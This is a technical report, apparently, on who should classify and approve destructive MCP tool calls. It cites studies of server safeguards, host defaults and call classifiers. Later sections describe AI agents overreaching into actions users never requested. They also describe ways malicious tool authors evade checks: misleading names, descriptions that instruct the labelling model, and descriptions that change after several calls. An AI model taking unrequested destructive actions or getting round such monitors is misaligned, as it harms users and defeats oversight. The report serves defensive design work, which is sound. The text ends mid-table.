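Tiered approval requires someone to assign each tool to a class and someone to make the dangerous calls wait for approval. In most MCP setups, different people do these jobs. The tool's author declares its effects in annotations, and the host's developer decides what the host does with them. If each leaves confirmation to the other, a destructive call can run without approval even though neither broke the standard.

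### Five candidates

A tool's developer knows details that the name doesn't show, such as whether `delete_database` removes the database at once or only marks it for removal in 30 days. One accurate label also serves everyone who installs the server. But the developer hasn't seen the databases that people will connect, and may be reluctant to add a warning. If models avoid tools labelled destructive, as SamMorrowDrums reports, an accurate label makes the tool less popular.

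The application developer knows which servers the host connects to, whose credentials it uses, and what the users need. The developer of the office assistant can refuse every call to `delete_database` because no user of the assistant should be dropping databases. But the developer has to classify other people's tools, often without reading their code, and check them again after each update.

The organisation that operates the agent usually bears the loss, so it has the best claim to decide whether a misdirected email is worse than a lost file. It can enforce that decision at a gateway, a program that the company's requests pass through. Since July 2026, requests to remote MCP servers have carried the tool's name in an HTTP header, and according to Model Context Protocol, a gateway can authorise calls from that header alone. A server can also have the host copy a chosen argument into a header.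 If that argument names the database, the gateway could block deletions from production and allow them in a test copy. Servers that run on an employee's own computer usually don't use HTTP, so calls to them don't pass through the gateway. A person using an agent at home has no organisation to make or enforce these decisions.

A registry can check many tools by the same criteria, whereas individual authors will define "destructive" differently. Shi and colleagues want tools to be published only if their descriptions match their code. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, point out that package managers mediate trust in ordinary software libraries, and that MCP has no equivalent layer. But a registry's check would apply only to the version it examined, and the owner of a remote server can later change the code without publishing anything.

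The user knows what the agent is supposed to be doing. Only the user can say that the invoice came from Halden Print and not Halden Press, so it makes sense to ask the user about a particular payment. That knowledge doesn't help the user decide which class `pay_invoice` belongs to, since the class depends on code the user will never read.

No single party has all the information, so it makes sense to divide the work. The tool's author can declare the worst that the tool can do, and a registry can check the declaration. The developer or the organisation can then relax the approval rule where the deployment justifies it, for instance when the tool can reach only a test copy of the database. The user is responsible for individual calls. This assumes that the later parties can trust the author's label.

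### What an untrusted hint is worth

MCP's designers argued about this before annotations entered the standard. According to Model Context Protocol, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but added, "I wonder how a client [in effect, the host] makes use of this flag". Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title.

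The standard is a compromise. It treats every annotation as a hint that hosts must distrust by default, but a host with reason to trust a particular server may rely on its hints as far as it sees fit. Hosmer's view survives in the Model Context Protocol documentation for C# developers, which instructs hosts never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

A host can safely believe a warning from any server, because a false warning causes only a needless prompt. But a warning adds nothing if the host follows MCP's defaults, which already assume the worst about an unlabelled tool. Each of the four hints can only make such a host more lenient, and an untrusted server shouldn't be able to do that. Ignoring the hints, as Hosmer wanted, causes extra prompts without making the host less safe, provided that the host assumes the worst. Many hosts don't, as the measurements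 below show.

The standard doesn't define a trusted server either. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can reasonably base its rules on their annotations. The maintainers say that most hosts trust any server that is installed, so one that somebody found on the internet is trusted as much as the company's own.

### Hints and contracts

The maintainers distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which software enforces. For example, `readOnlyHint: true` on a database tool is a hint, while a database login that can't write is a contract, because the database rejects the change whatever the tool's author declared. They use this distinction to judge proposals for new annotations. A good hint should still be useful when some servers get it wrong. If a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, it belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

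`readOnlyHint` is a borderline case by that test. The maintainers concede that a host can't act on it when it comes from an untrusted server, since skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the host trusts the label. It works as one input among several. For example, a host might skip the prompt only if the tool is labelled read-only and its credentials also lack write access.

The maintainers also suggest that an organisation that runs both the server and the host can try out new labels in `_meta`, a free-form field in a tool's definition. It could mark `pay_invoice` as a transaction there today. Other companies' hosts won't recognise the label, so this works for internal tools but doesn't help somebody who installs a public server.

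### The proposals in late 2026

Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a proposal becomes a draft once it has a sponsor. MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists four drafts. Three are relevant to approval: run-time labels for single calls, trust and sensitivity annotations from GitHub and OpenAI, and a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The fourth covers model preferences.

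The trust and sensitivity draft, under which a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall, is the closest to the session rules described earlier. Model Context Protocol (2026) also described narrower hints in March. `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data out, and `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 submitted an experimental Python library that lets a server declare the sensitivity of its data, where the data goes, and how severe the outcome of a call could be.

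None of this reached the July 2026 revision. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to tool annotations. The revision did tighten the rules for a server's own questions. In the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server may ask a question such as "Delete 3 files?" only while it is handling a request, so that prompts never appear unexpectedly. Under the protocol, hosts still "MUST" distrust annotations from untrusted servers, but there only "SHOULD" be a human who can deny a call.

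The next revision probably won't change much here. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, sets the release for 30 March 2027 and names five priority areas, none of which covers risk labels for tools. It mentions content annotations, which describe intended audience and priority, and suggests dropping them if nobody finds them useful. Older proposals now need sponsorship from a working group or the core maintainers before their next formal review. The group working on tool annotations is an interest group, which can only make recommendations, so its support isn't enough.

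Under Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), every proposal must be final by mid-January, two and a half months before the release. The protocol's official index of accepted and final proposals contained none of the annotation drafts in its entries up to October. The roadmap allows for unlisted work, so a late addition is possible, but a designer should plan on the existing four hints for most of 2027.

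### What servers do before a destructive call

The November 2026 study by Yao and colleagues measured how deployed software declares tool classes and acts on them. The official registry linked to 29,242 GitHub repositories, of which 17,554 were public, active, original projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. The researchers selected the 200 with the most stars and a random 800 of the others, and read the code without running it. They examined more closely a sample of 366 tools that a rule-based detector had flagged as possibly destructive, and found that 269 were destructive.

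Their definition of a destructive tool is broader than the destroy class. A tool counts as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. `send_email`, `pay_invoice`, `delete_database` and a shell would all qualify.

Two language models from different companies coded each tool independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The models graded the server's own safeguard from T0 to T4. These "confirmation tiers" describe what the server does, not how much approval the call needs.

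| Tier | What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Labels the tool destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
| T2 | Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise runs | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

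T0 and T1 together make up 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%. The split between them is much less certain, as the interval for T0 alone runs from 43% to 88%. The tier labels seem reliable. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers and chose the same tier for 58. The researchers also edited the safeguards of 20 tools in copied repositories, and both models graded all 20 correctly.

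Even the few servers that do ask can often act without an answer. In the 1,000 repositories, 168 tools use elicitation by default before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 100 of them fall back on a flag that the model can set, 30 proceed, and only 38 refuse.

### What hosts do by default

The researchers also chose 41 open-source hosts, favouring the most popular in each category. Twenty-five are applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 are SDKs, which developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation. A second agent from another company repeated the work for 20 hosts and reached the same result for all of them.

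| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decide from the annotations | 1 | 0 |
| Let a classifier decide | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

The command-line version of OpenAI's Codex is the host that decides from annotations. In 39 of the other 40 hosts, a destructive label made no difference because the host either prompted anyway or ignored it. The exception was Qwen Code, which uses the classifier. A tool author who marks `delete_database` as destructive therefore changes the outcome in very few hosts.

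The causes of this gap are partly reasonable. Twelve of the SDKs offer an approval option, or a hook where a developer can add one, and leave the choice to whoever builds the application. Some server authors expect hosts to ask for approval. One mapping server skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Each assumption would be sound if the other party did what was expected of it.

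### Pairing the two sides

To see how often they don't, the researchers paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call under default settings. The result depends on both sides, as three of the hosts illustrate:

| Server's safeguard | VS Code (prompts) | Goose (relays questions only) | Cline (does neither) |
|---|---|---|---|
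| Destructive label | Host asks | Runs | Runs |
| Plain `confirm` flag | Host asks | Runs | Runs |
| Elicitation, otherwise proceeds | Host asks | Server asks | Runs |
| Elicitation, otherwise refuses | Host asks | Server asks | Refuses |

Across the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs run without an approval step. The host prompts the user in 31.9%, and a classifier decides in 3.9%. The server asks the user in 2.9%, which includes a few tools that send the user to an approval page outside the host. Across all 41 hosts, 74.9% of pairs run without an approval step.

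Because servers so rarely ask for approval, the 60.7% is close to the share of applications that have no approval step (16 of 25, or 64%). It therefore depends heavily on which applications the researchers picked. When they added seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, the 60.7% fell to 47.5%, because almost none of the added pairs counted as unapproved. For those products, though, the researchers had to rely on the vendors' documentation.

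### What each side could change

The study then recalculates the results under three other sets of defaults. The last column covers tools that the detector flagged but proved harmless, so it gives some idea of the number of needless prompts. All figures are for the 25 applications.

| Defaults | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs that the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs where the user is asked |
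|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is labelled safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless its server gets an answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying every question achieves little, because a host can relay only the questions that a server sends. The change is still worth making for the tools that do send questions, but most of the problem would remain even if the whole ecosystem supported elicitation.

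Prompting by default, unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive, is far more effective. This rule is close to MCP's own assumption about unlabelled tools. The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools whose authors gave them one of those labels, and is the risk hosts would take by believing every hint. Including the destructive tools that the detector missed raises this figure to at least 10.6% across all hosts. A host could skip the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, which would catch those wrongly labelled non-destructive, but it would also prompt more often.

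The user would have to answer many more prompts, for 82.6% of the harmless flagged pairs instead of 32.5%. If hosts ignored labels and prompted for everything, that share would be 100% and no destructive pair would run unapproved. Trusting the labels thus spares the user fewer than one in five of these prompts and lets 5.4% of the destructive pairs run unapproved, which is a poor trade-off. It would improve if tool authors labelled more of their harmless tools. The 82.6% covers only tools that the detector had flagged, so it shouldn't be read as the share for ordinary reads.

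If every tool refused, no call would run without approval, but 71.0% of the pairs would stop working. Some of those refusals would make no sense, because in 14.4% of pairs across all hosts, the host prompts, the user approves, and the server still refuses because it can't detect the approval. The researchers suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers would need to refuse only when nobody had been asked. This would reverse the trust problem, since the server would have to rely on the host's declaration.

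These results suggest that the host should act on a tool's class. The host's default determines most outcomes, and changing 16 applications would protect their users against thousands of servers whose authors may never add a confirmation. Developers building on an SDK should switch approval on, because all 16 kits ship with it off.

### A second count, and what defaults leave out

Majeed and colleagues surveyed far more applications in less depth. They ran 46 search queries on GitHub, dropped repositories with fewer than 10 stars, and had a language model pick out the programs that use MCP servers. In a check of 30 picks, 29 were correct. Of the final 1,723 applications, 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until somebody approves it. Logging was much more common, at 90.8%, and 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off. Among chat applications, NextChat passes the model's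 request straight to the tool and only logs it, while ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user has to answer.

The closest figure from Yao and colleagues is 8 of 25 applications, or 32%, excluding the one with a classifier. Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step anywhere in an application's code, so a program that ships with approval switched off could count towards their 37.2% but not towards the 32%. The 25 applications are also a hand-picked group of popular ones. Still, both methods gave a share of roughly a third, which makes it less likely that the choice of 25 produced the result.

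The pairing gives every application equal weight, however many users it has, and every tool equal weight, however often agents call it, so neither figure is a share of users or of calls. The figures also assume default settings, which people change. A company that turned on approval in Cline still counts as unapproved, and a VS Code user who allows every tool still counts as protected. Finding out which of these is more common would require records from the hosts showing what people set, how many prompts they saw and how they answered.

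## Tests of inferring a tool's class from code and documentation

If a tool's annotations are blank or there is no reason to trust them, a host or registry can try to infer the tool's class from other evidence. In tests, a simple keyword rule missed most destructive tools. Language models did much better, but several of the tests measured only whether a model interpreted a tool's description the way people did, and the description can be wrong.

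### Four kinds of evidence

In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider the many programs that could fit one tool description and rule some out with each further piece of evidence. They call a vulnerability necessary if every remaining program has it and plausible if at least one does. The same distinction works for consequence classes. Any program accurately named `delete_database` deletes something, so the name alone is enough to put it in the destroy class. A tool called `sync_contacts` might delete contacts or only add them, so its class can't be determined from its name.

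A tool's name and description are the weakest evidence of its class, since its author can write anything there. The schema is a little stronger because the tool has to accept the arguments it lists. An argument called `amount` suggests a payment, and a file path suggests file access. If the tool wraps a web service, the HTTP method of the underlying request is a similar clue, although some searches use POST only because the query is long, and some GET links change data. The code is better evidence of what the tool can do, as long as the reader can follow it into libraries and outside services. Running the tool in a sandbox is the best way to show that it has an effect, but a run without that effect is weak evidence that the tool can't cause it, because different arguments might trigger it.

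A tool's code isn't always available. Of 18,770 active servers in the official MCP registry, Zhang and colleagues found 3,007 (16.0%) that offered a remote connection but neither a package nor a source repository. Descriptions can still be enough when the tool's purpose implies its effect. Using only names, descriptions and schemas, the researchers' software identified 94 of the 95 tools that tests had confirmed could pass an attacker's text to the model. However, it flagged 143 of the 177 tools in the study, and the researchers either couldn't confirm or couldn't safely test the other 49 it flagged, so its false-positive rate is unknown.

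### Stowaway

Android researchers faced a similar problem because the documentation for Android 2.2 gave permission requirements for only 78 methods, the operations an app can ask the system to perform. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) worked out the rest by experiment. They modified Android to log every permission check and called its methods with automatically generated arguments. A standard test generator reached 60% of the 16,732 methods, and a second program, whose tests a person could edit, raised coverage to 85%.

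The tests found 1,259 methods that checked a permission, while the documentation listed only 78. The tests also contradicted the documentation for 6 of those 78. Some checks depended on a method's arguments or on the order of the calls, so the researchers had to verify the map of methods to permissions by hand.

Their analysis program, Stowaway, used this map to work out from an app's code which permissions the app could need. If the code didn't show whether an app read or changed a data source, Stowaway assumed the app might do either. About a third of the 940 apps tested requested permissions they didn't need. In a manual check of 40 apps, 3 of Stowaway's 42 warnings were wrong. The paper calls this a 7% false-positive rate, though it is the share of warnings that were wrong, not the share of harmless cases that were flagged. Two of the three errors came from apps that ran shell commands,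 which the map didn't cover.

An equivalent map for MCP would be harder to build. Android apps all call the same system methods, so one map served every app, while each MCP server defines its own tools. The researchers could also log Android's permission checks. MCP has none, so an observer has to watch files and network connections instead.

### Classifying from the name, description and schema

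Yan tested how well the language model Claude Sonnet 5 could assign action types to tools from their metadata. Yan picked 120 tools from a collection of 538, making sure to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases, and three people first labelled them from the same metadata. After refining the model's instructions on 20 of the tools, Yan tested it on the other 100. The model's complete set of action labels matched the people's for 69% of these tools, and its main action matched for 90%. It agreed with them on data sensitivity for 77.8%, and on whether the tool affects other people, money or the physical world for 86.9%.

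Simpler methods did worse than the model. This comparison slightly overstates the model's performance because it covers all 120 tools, including the 20 that Yan had used for refinement.

| Method | All action labels match | Main action matches |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad access level (read, write or admin) | 16.7% | 75.8% |
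| Copying the labels of the most similarly worded tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The first column matters more for approval, because missing secondary labels don't count as errors in the second. A tool that mainly searches records but can also delete them may count as a match in the second column even if the method missed its ability to delete.

Yan also had the model classify 10 difficult and 10 clear tools ten times each. It gave the clear tools the same labels every time, but its action labels for 5 of the difficult tools varied between runs. Yan set a confidence threshold below which a host could ask the user, but only 3 of the 120 tools fell below it.

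The people who labelled the tools didn't run them or look at their code. If a description leaves out an upload to an outside service, the people and the model may both miss it, and the test counts their shared mistake as agreement. Each label also covers a whole tool, so it can't distinguish a harmless shell call from a dangerous one.

### Finding destructive tools in code

A program that classifies tools from code must first find where the tools are registered, and developers register them in many ways. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) identifies 56 registration patterns across seven programming languages. The software that Shi and colleagues used to compare descriptions with code recognises four patterns, all in Python.

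Yao and colleagues measured how many destructive tools their detector missed. It flagged a tool if its name contained a verb such as "delete", "send" or "transfer" and didn't start with a word such as "get" or "list". It also flagged a tool if it had a destructive annotation, a description that mentioned permanent effects, or a confirmation prompt in its code. To check the detector, they had two language models list every tool in 40 repositories, which contained 319 destructive tools.

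| Result | Destructive tools |
|---|---|
| The detector never found the tool | 131 |
| It found the tool but didn't flag it | 134 |
| It flagged the tool | 54 |

The false-negative rate was therefore 83%. Finding more of the tools would only partly reduce it, because the detector flagged only 54 of the 188 destructive tools it found. Many of the missed tools came from framework wrappers or tables that generate tools automatically.

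The detector flagged few harmless tools. Of 366 flagged tools that the researchers examined across their larger sample, 97 were harmless. If that share also held in the 40 repositories, the detector wrongly flagged about 20 of their 1,200 harmless tools, or under 2%. The researchers built it to select tools for study and corrected their estimates for the tools it missed. A host that relied on a similar list of verbs to protect its users would have no such correction.

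### Generating permissions for a whole server

AgentBound's generator uses language models to write a manifest from a server's code and documentation. For each of 296 popular servers, Bühler and colleagues had a small model write five draft manifests and a larger model merge them into one. A manifest covers the whole server and doesn't assign resources to individual tools.

The headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on developers' replies. The researchers posted manifests to the repositories of 96 servers, and 74% of these posts received no reply. Developers accepted 17 manifests as correct, rejected 4 and were still discussing another 4. The 80.9% is 17 out of 21, which excludes the unsettled cases. Counting those as failures would lower it to 68%, and the developers who didn't reply might have judged differently. No developer pointed out a missing capability, but a maintainer who glances at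 a plausible list could easily overlook one.

Two of the authors also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (96.5%), partly because most servers don't use most capabilities, which made many of the decisions easy. The generator omitted 23 capabilities that the two authors had listed and added 6 that they hadn't. The paper also reports that the generator found 96% of the capabilities needed. With 23 omissions, that would require each server to need about 12 capabilities, but manifests in the full collection listed roughly three. At that rate, the generator would have missed about one in seven of the capabilities needed.

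The best label for confining a tool can also be the wrong one for approving its calls. When the researchers gave the generator Android's list of permissions, it labelled some servers as able to read text messages or use a camera. The researchers counted these labels as errors because the servers did this by sending commands to a connected phone, so the correct capability was running system commands. A sandbox has to be configured for those commands, but a user deciding whether to approve a call would rather know that it reads text messages.

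### What agreement between labellers means

Every one of these tests needs reference labels, and labellers don't always agree. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time without looking. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

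Yao and colleagues used two language models to code the 366 tools, and the models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases. Roughly 73% of the tools were destructive, so two coders guessing at that rate would agree 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.89 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.72, close to the published 0.70. For the confirmation tier, which describes what the server does before a destructive action, agreement was 95% and kappa was 0.93.

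The tier is easier to agree on because a careful reader can see in the code whether the tool asks the user and what happens if no answer comes. It is harder to agree on whether an action is destructive. That depends on how hard the action is to undo, which may depend on backups and on other people. In all five disputes in the human check of the labels, the models had called an action destructive and the people considered it reversible or harmless.

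High agreement between two models doesn't prove that the labels are right, since both can make the same mistake. The tests with known answers used edited tools and 30 artificial servers, and they checked the tiers but not destructiveness.

Risk levels are even harder to infer. Li and colleagues had three models rate 6,108 tools from L1 to L5. The ratings differed by two or more levels on 777 of the tools, and the models agreed much less on one collection than on the other.

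| Collection | All three models agree | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Seal-Tools | 84.4% | 0.856 |
| UltraTool | 45.7% | 0.523 |

Krippendorff's alpha is a measure like kappa that works for more than two labellers. UltraTool's descriptions are more abstract, so the models had to guess more. The human researcher matched the final labels exactly 60% of the time, but that agreement also looks weaker by this kind of measure, with a weighted kappa of only 0.362. Nearly all the tools were L1 or L2, so much of the agreement could have come by chance.

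### Running the tool

*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, MCP-FSD, that looks for tools that can read files they shouldn't. It first has a language model screen the code. On 300 human-labelled tools, this kind of screening missed 6 of 205 problem tools and wrongly flagged 1 of the other 95. That is far better than the verb rules did, though the question was narrower.

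MCP-FSD then runs the servers that look suspicious. It estimates which folders a tool needs, puts a file of fake credentials outside them, and makes three attempts:

1. Without a sandbox, a malicious request has to return the fake credentials.
2. Inside a sandbox limited to the estimated folders, an ordinary request has to work.
3. Inside the same sandbox, the malicious request has to fail.

The researchers confirmed 150 cases this way. In 136 of them, the tool's response contained the fake credentials word for word, so the tool had almost certainly read the file.

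The method is much weaker at showing that a tool is safe. It works only for servers that start, and the researchers could sort 4,806 of the 21,097 listed servers by capability. Nobody checked the estimated folders against an expert's judgement. The test also looks mainly for file contents in the response, and a tool that deletes a file has no contents to return. To detect deletions, a tester would have to compare the files before and after each call. Huang and colleagues did something similar in one case study, where a tool wrote a marker file outside its storage folder, but they didn't measure writes and deletions systematically.

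### One tool, four answers

The tool `git_add` in Anthropic's Git server shows how the evidence can conflict. It stages files, which means marking them for inclusion in the next version that Git records. Before a fix in early 2026, the four kinds of evidence pointed to different classes:

| Evidence | Finding | Class it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Stages files in a repository | Write, easy to undo |
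| Schema | Accepts a repository and a list of file paths | Write, with access to some files |
| Code | Passes the paths to a library without checking that they are inside the repository | Write, and possibly a read of private files |
| Sandbox tests | A second tool, which displays staged changes, returns the fake credentials | Write, and a confirmed read of private files |

The server runs locally, so there is no HTTP method to check. A host that used only the name and schema would probably let the tool run and log the call. The server's code gives reason for suspicion, but the reading happens in the library, so someone who examined only the server's code couldn't be sure of the result.

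Running `git_add` alone wouldn't have been enough to classify it either, because it only returns a confirmation that it staged the files. The testers got the files' contents when they called the second tool. The fixed version rejects files outside the repository, so a label based on the old test would now be too strict. Anyone who infers classes this way has to repeat the work after each update.

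### Weighing the two errors

A destructive tool mislabeled as harmless runs without approval, while a false alarm only adds a prompt. Yan simulated a rule that blocked one category of action at a time. Using the model's labels, the rule let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of the tools it should have let through. Asking the user about low-confidence labels reduced the share wrongly let through to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%.

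Suppose a registry has 1,000 tools, of which 210 are destructive, roughly the share in the 40 repositories. The published error rates would give these results:

| Method | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Harmless tools that cause prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every tool | 0 | 790 |
| Verb rules | 174 | About 13 |
| Language model | 29 | 32 |
| Language model, asking when unsure | 23 | 55 |

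The rates come from different test sets, and Yan's was deliberately difficult, so the table is only a rough guide. Asking when unsure catches 6 more destructive tools and adds prompts for 23 harmless ones. This is worthwhile if letting a destructive tool run without approval is more than about four times as bad as flagging a harmless one. That is clearly true of `delete_database` but may not be true of a tool that renames projects.

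The number of prompts also depends on how often the agent calls each tool. A host normally stores a tool's label, so one mistake affects every later call. A harmless tool mislabeled as needing approval would cause 500 needless prompts a month if the agent called it 500 times. But a person only has to correct the label once, so it makes sense to check the most frequently used tools first.

As with annotations, a host can rely more on evidence that a tool is risky than on evidence that it is safe. A tool named `delete_records` would need approval regardless of its description, while `get_records` would run without approval only if its code or login also ruled out changes.

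The consequences of the two errors are reversed when the inferred label controls a sandbox. If AgentBound's generator omits a capability, the sandbox blocks something the server needs, and the user notices the failure. If it adds one, the server gets access it shouldn't have, and probably nobody notices. The 6 added capabilities may therefore matter more than the 23 omissions.

### Authors who want to mislead

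Yan tested only ordinary metadata. A malicious author can easily give a dangerous tool a harmless name, or use its description to instruct the classifying model how to label it. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. Even among descriptions written in good faith, about one in ten conflicts with the code.

A tool's author can also hide an effect in code, though this takes more work. Bühler and colleagues describe a malicious maps server that assembles an attacker's address from character codes, so searching the code for suspicious addresses would find nothing. Their sandbox blocked the connection because the server had permission to contact only the real maps service. Watching a server for a short time is less reliable than confining it. In another example, a weather tool changes its description after the third call, so a tester who stopped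 after two would have approved it.

Tools on a remote server without published code are the hardest for an outsider to classify. The host can't read the code or run it in a sandbox, and the server's responses may not show what a tool did. If the host has no reason to trust the server's author, it should keep MCP's default and treat the tools as destructive.

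## Tests of classifiers that judge each call as it happens

Labelling `pay_invoice` as a transaction doesn't show whether the user asked for a particular payment. Some hosts use a classifier to judge each call in the context of the conversation that led to it. By late 2026, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all offered one, and in Claude Code and Cursor it was the default for new users. A classifier can also handle shell commands, which no fixed label fits. But it is harder to test than a label, because the same call can be right in one conversation and wrong in another.

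### The three tiers of auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode sends only some calls to its classifier. Anthropic described three tiers in March 2026:

| Tier | Calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and calls that match the user's own narrow allow rules | Run |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project | Run |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools | The classifier decides |

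The first two tiers are essentially fixed consequence classes, one for reads and one for reversible writes. Anthropic lets project edits run because developers can review them afterwards through version control. It has since added exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, edits to protected files now go to the classifier, and the first read outside the working folder prompts the user.

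In tier 3, the classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the call, the second stage reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only on the few that look risky.

Anthropic tried other inputs before limiting the classifier to the user's messages and the agent's calls. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Leaving out the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. With the chosen input, if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a search or made it up.

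### Consequences and consent

Anthropic's default block rules fall into four groups, which overlap with the consequence classes:

| Group | Examples | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Mass deletion of cloud storage, sending internal data outside | Destroy, communicate |
| Degrade security | Turning off logging, changing the agent's own permissions | Write |
| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from an unknown source, searching for passwords | Any, including read |
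| Bypass review or affect others | Releasing to production, changing jobs the agent didn't create | Write, destroy |

None of the groups is about spending money, so these defaults suit a coding agent better than the office assistant.

An ordinary class scheme would require approval for every call in these groups, but auto mode also considers whether the user has already given it. Anthropic now divides the block rules into two kinds. A "hard deny" rule applies whatever the user says, and the built-in one covers data exfiltration. A "soft deny" rule doesn't apply if the action falls under a listed exception or the user specifically described it. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Similarly, the office assistant would be authorised to delete a database if the user named it and asked for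 its deletion, but not if the user only asked it to tidy up the databases.

*Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction was in the user's message. This fits the design, but it means the classifier offers little protection against a user who asks for the wrong thing.

A user can also forbid an action. For example, if the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

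The agent can try a safer route after a refusal, so a false alarm often leads to only one retry. If the refusals continue during an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such runs. By November, it left the blocked action undone and let the agent continue.

### Anthropic's March 2026 tests

Anthropic ran the first tests itself, on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
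|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from employees' sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous calls missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous calls missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage avoids about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 calls, but it lets through roughly another 10% of the overreaching actions. An organisation that is more worried about losing a database than about being interrupted might reasonably want a stricter setting than the one Anthropic chose.

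The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday use, and also the least precise. It corresponds to about 9 of the 52 actions. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = 9% to 30%

The true rate for similar actions could therefore be anywhere from about one in eleven to almost one in three. This range accounts only for chance variation. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose the classifier's input, which probably makes the result somewhat better than it would be on new cases.

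In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement on running without checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

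### The August 2026 results

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks and inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

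Apollo withheld a set of attacks from Anthropic. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is better evidence of improvement than the overall figure, since Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the attacks it knew. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

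Anthropic also compared real auto-mode sessions with manually approved ones from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manually approved ones.

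These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged as well. In this invented example, both modes are equally dangerous and every harmful session gets a flag:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
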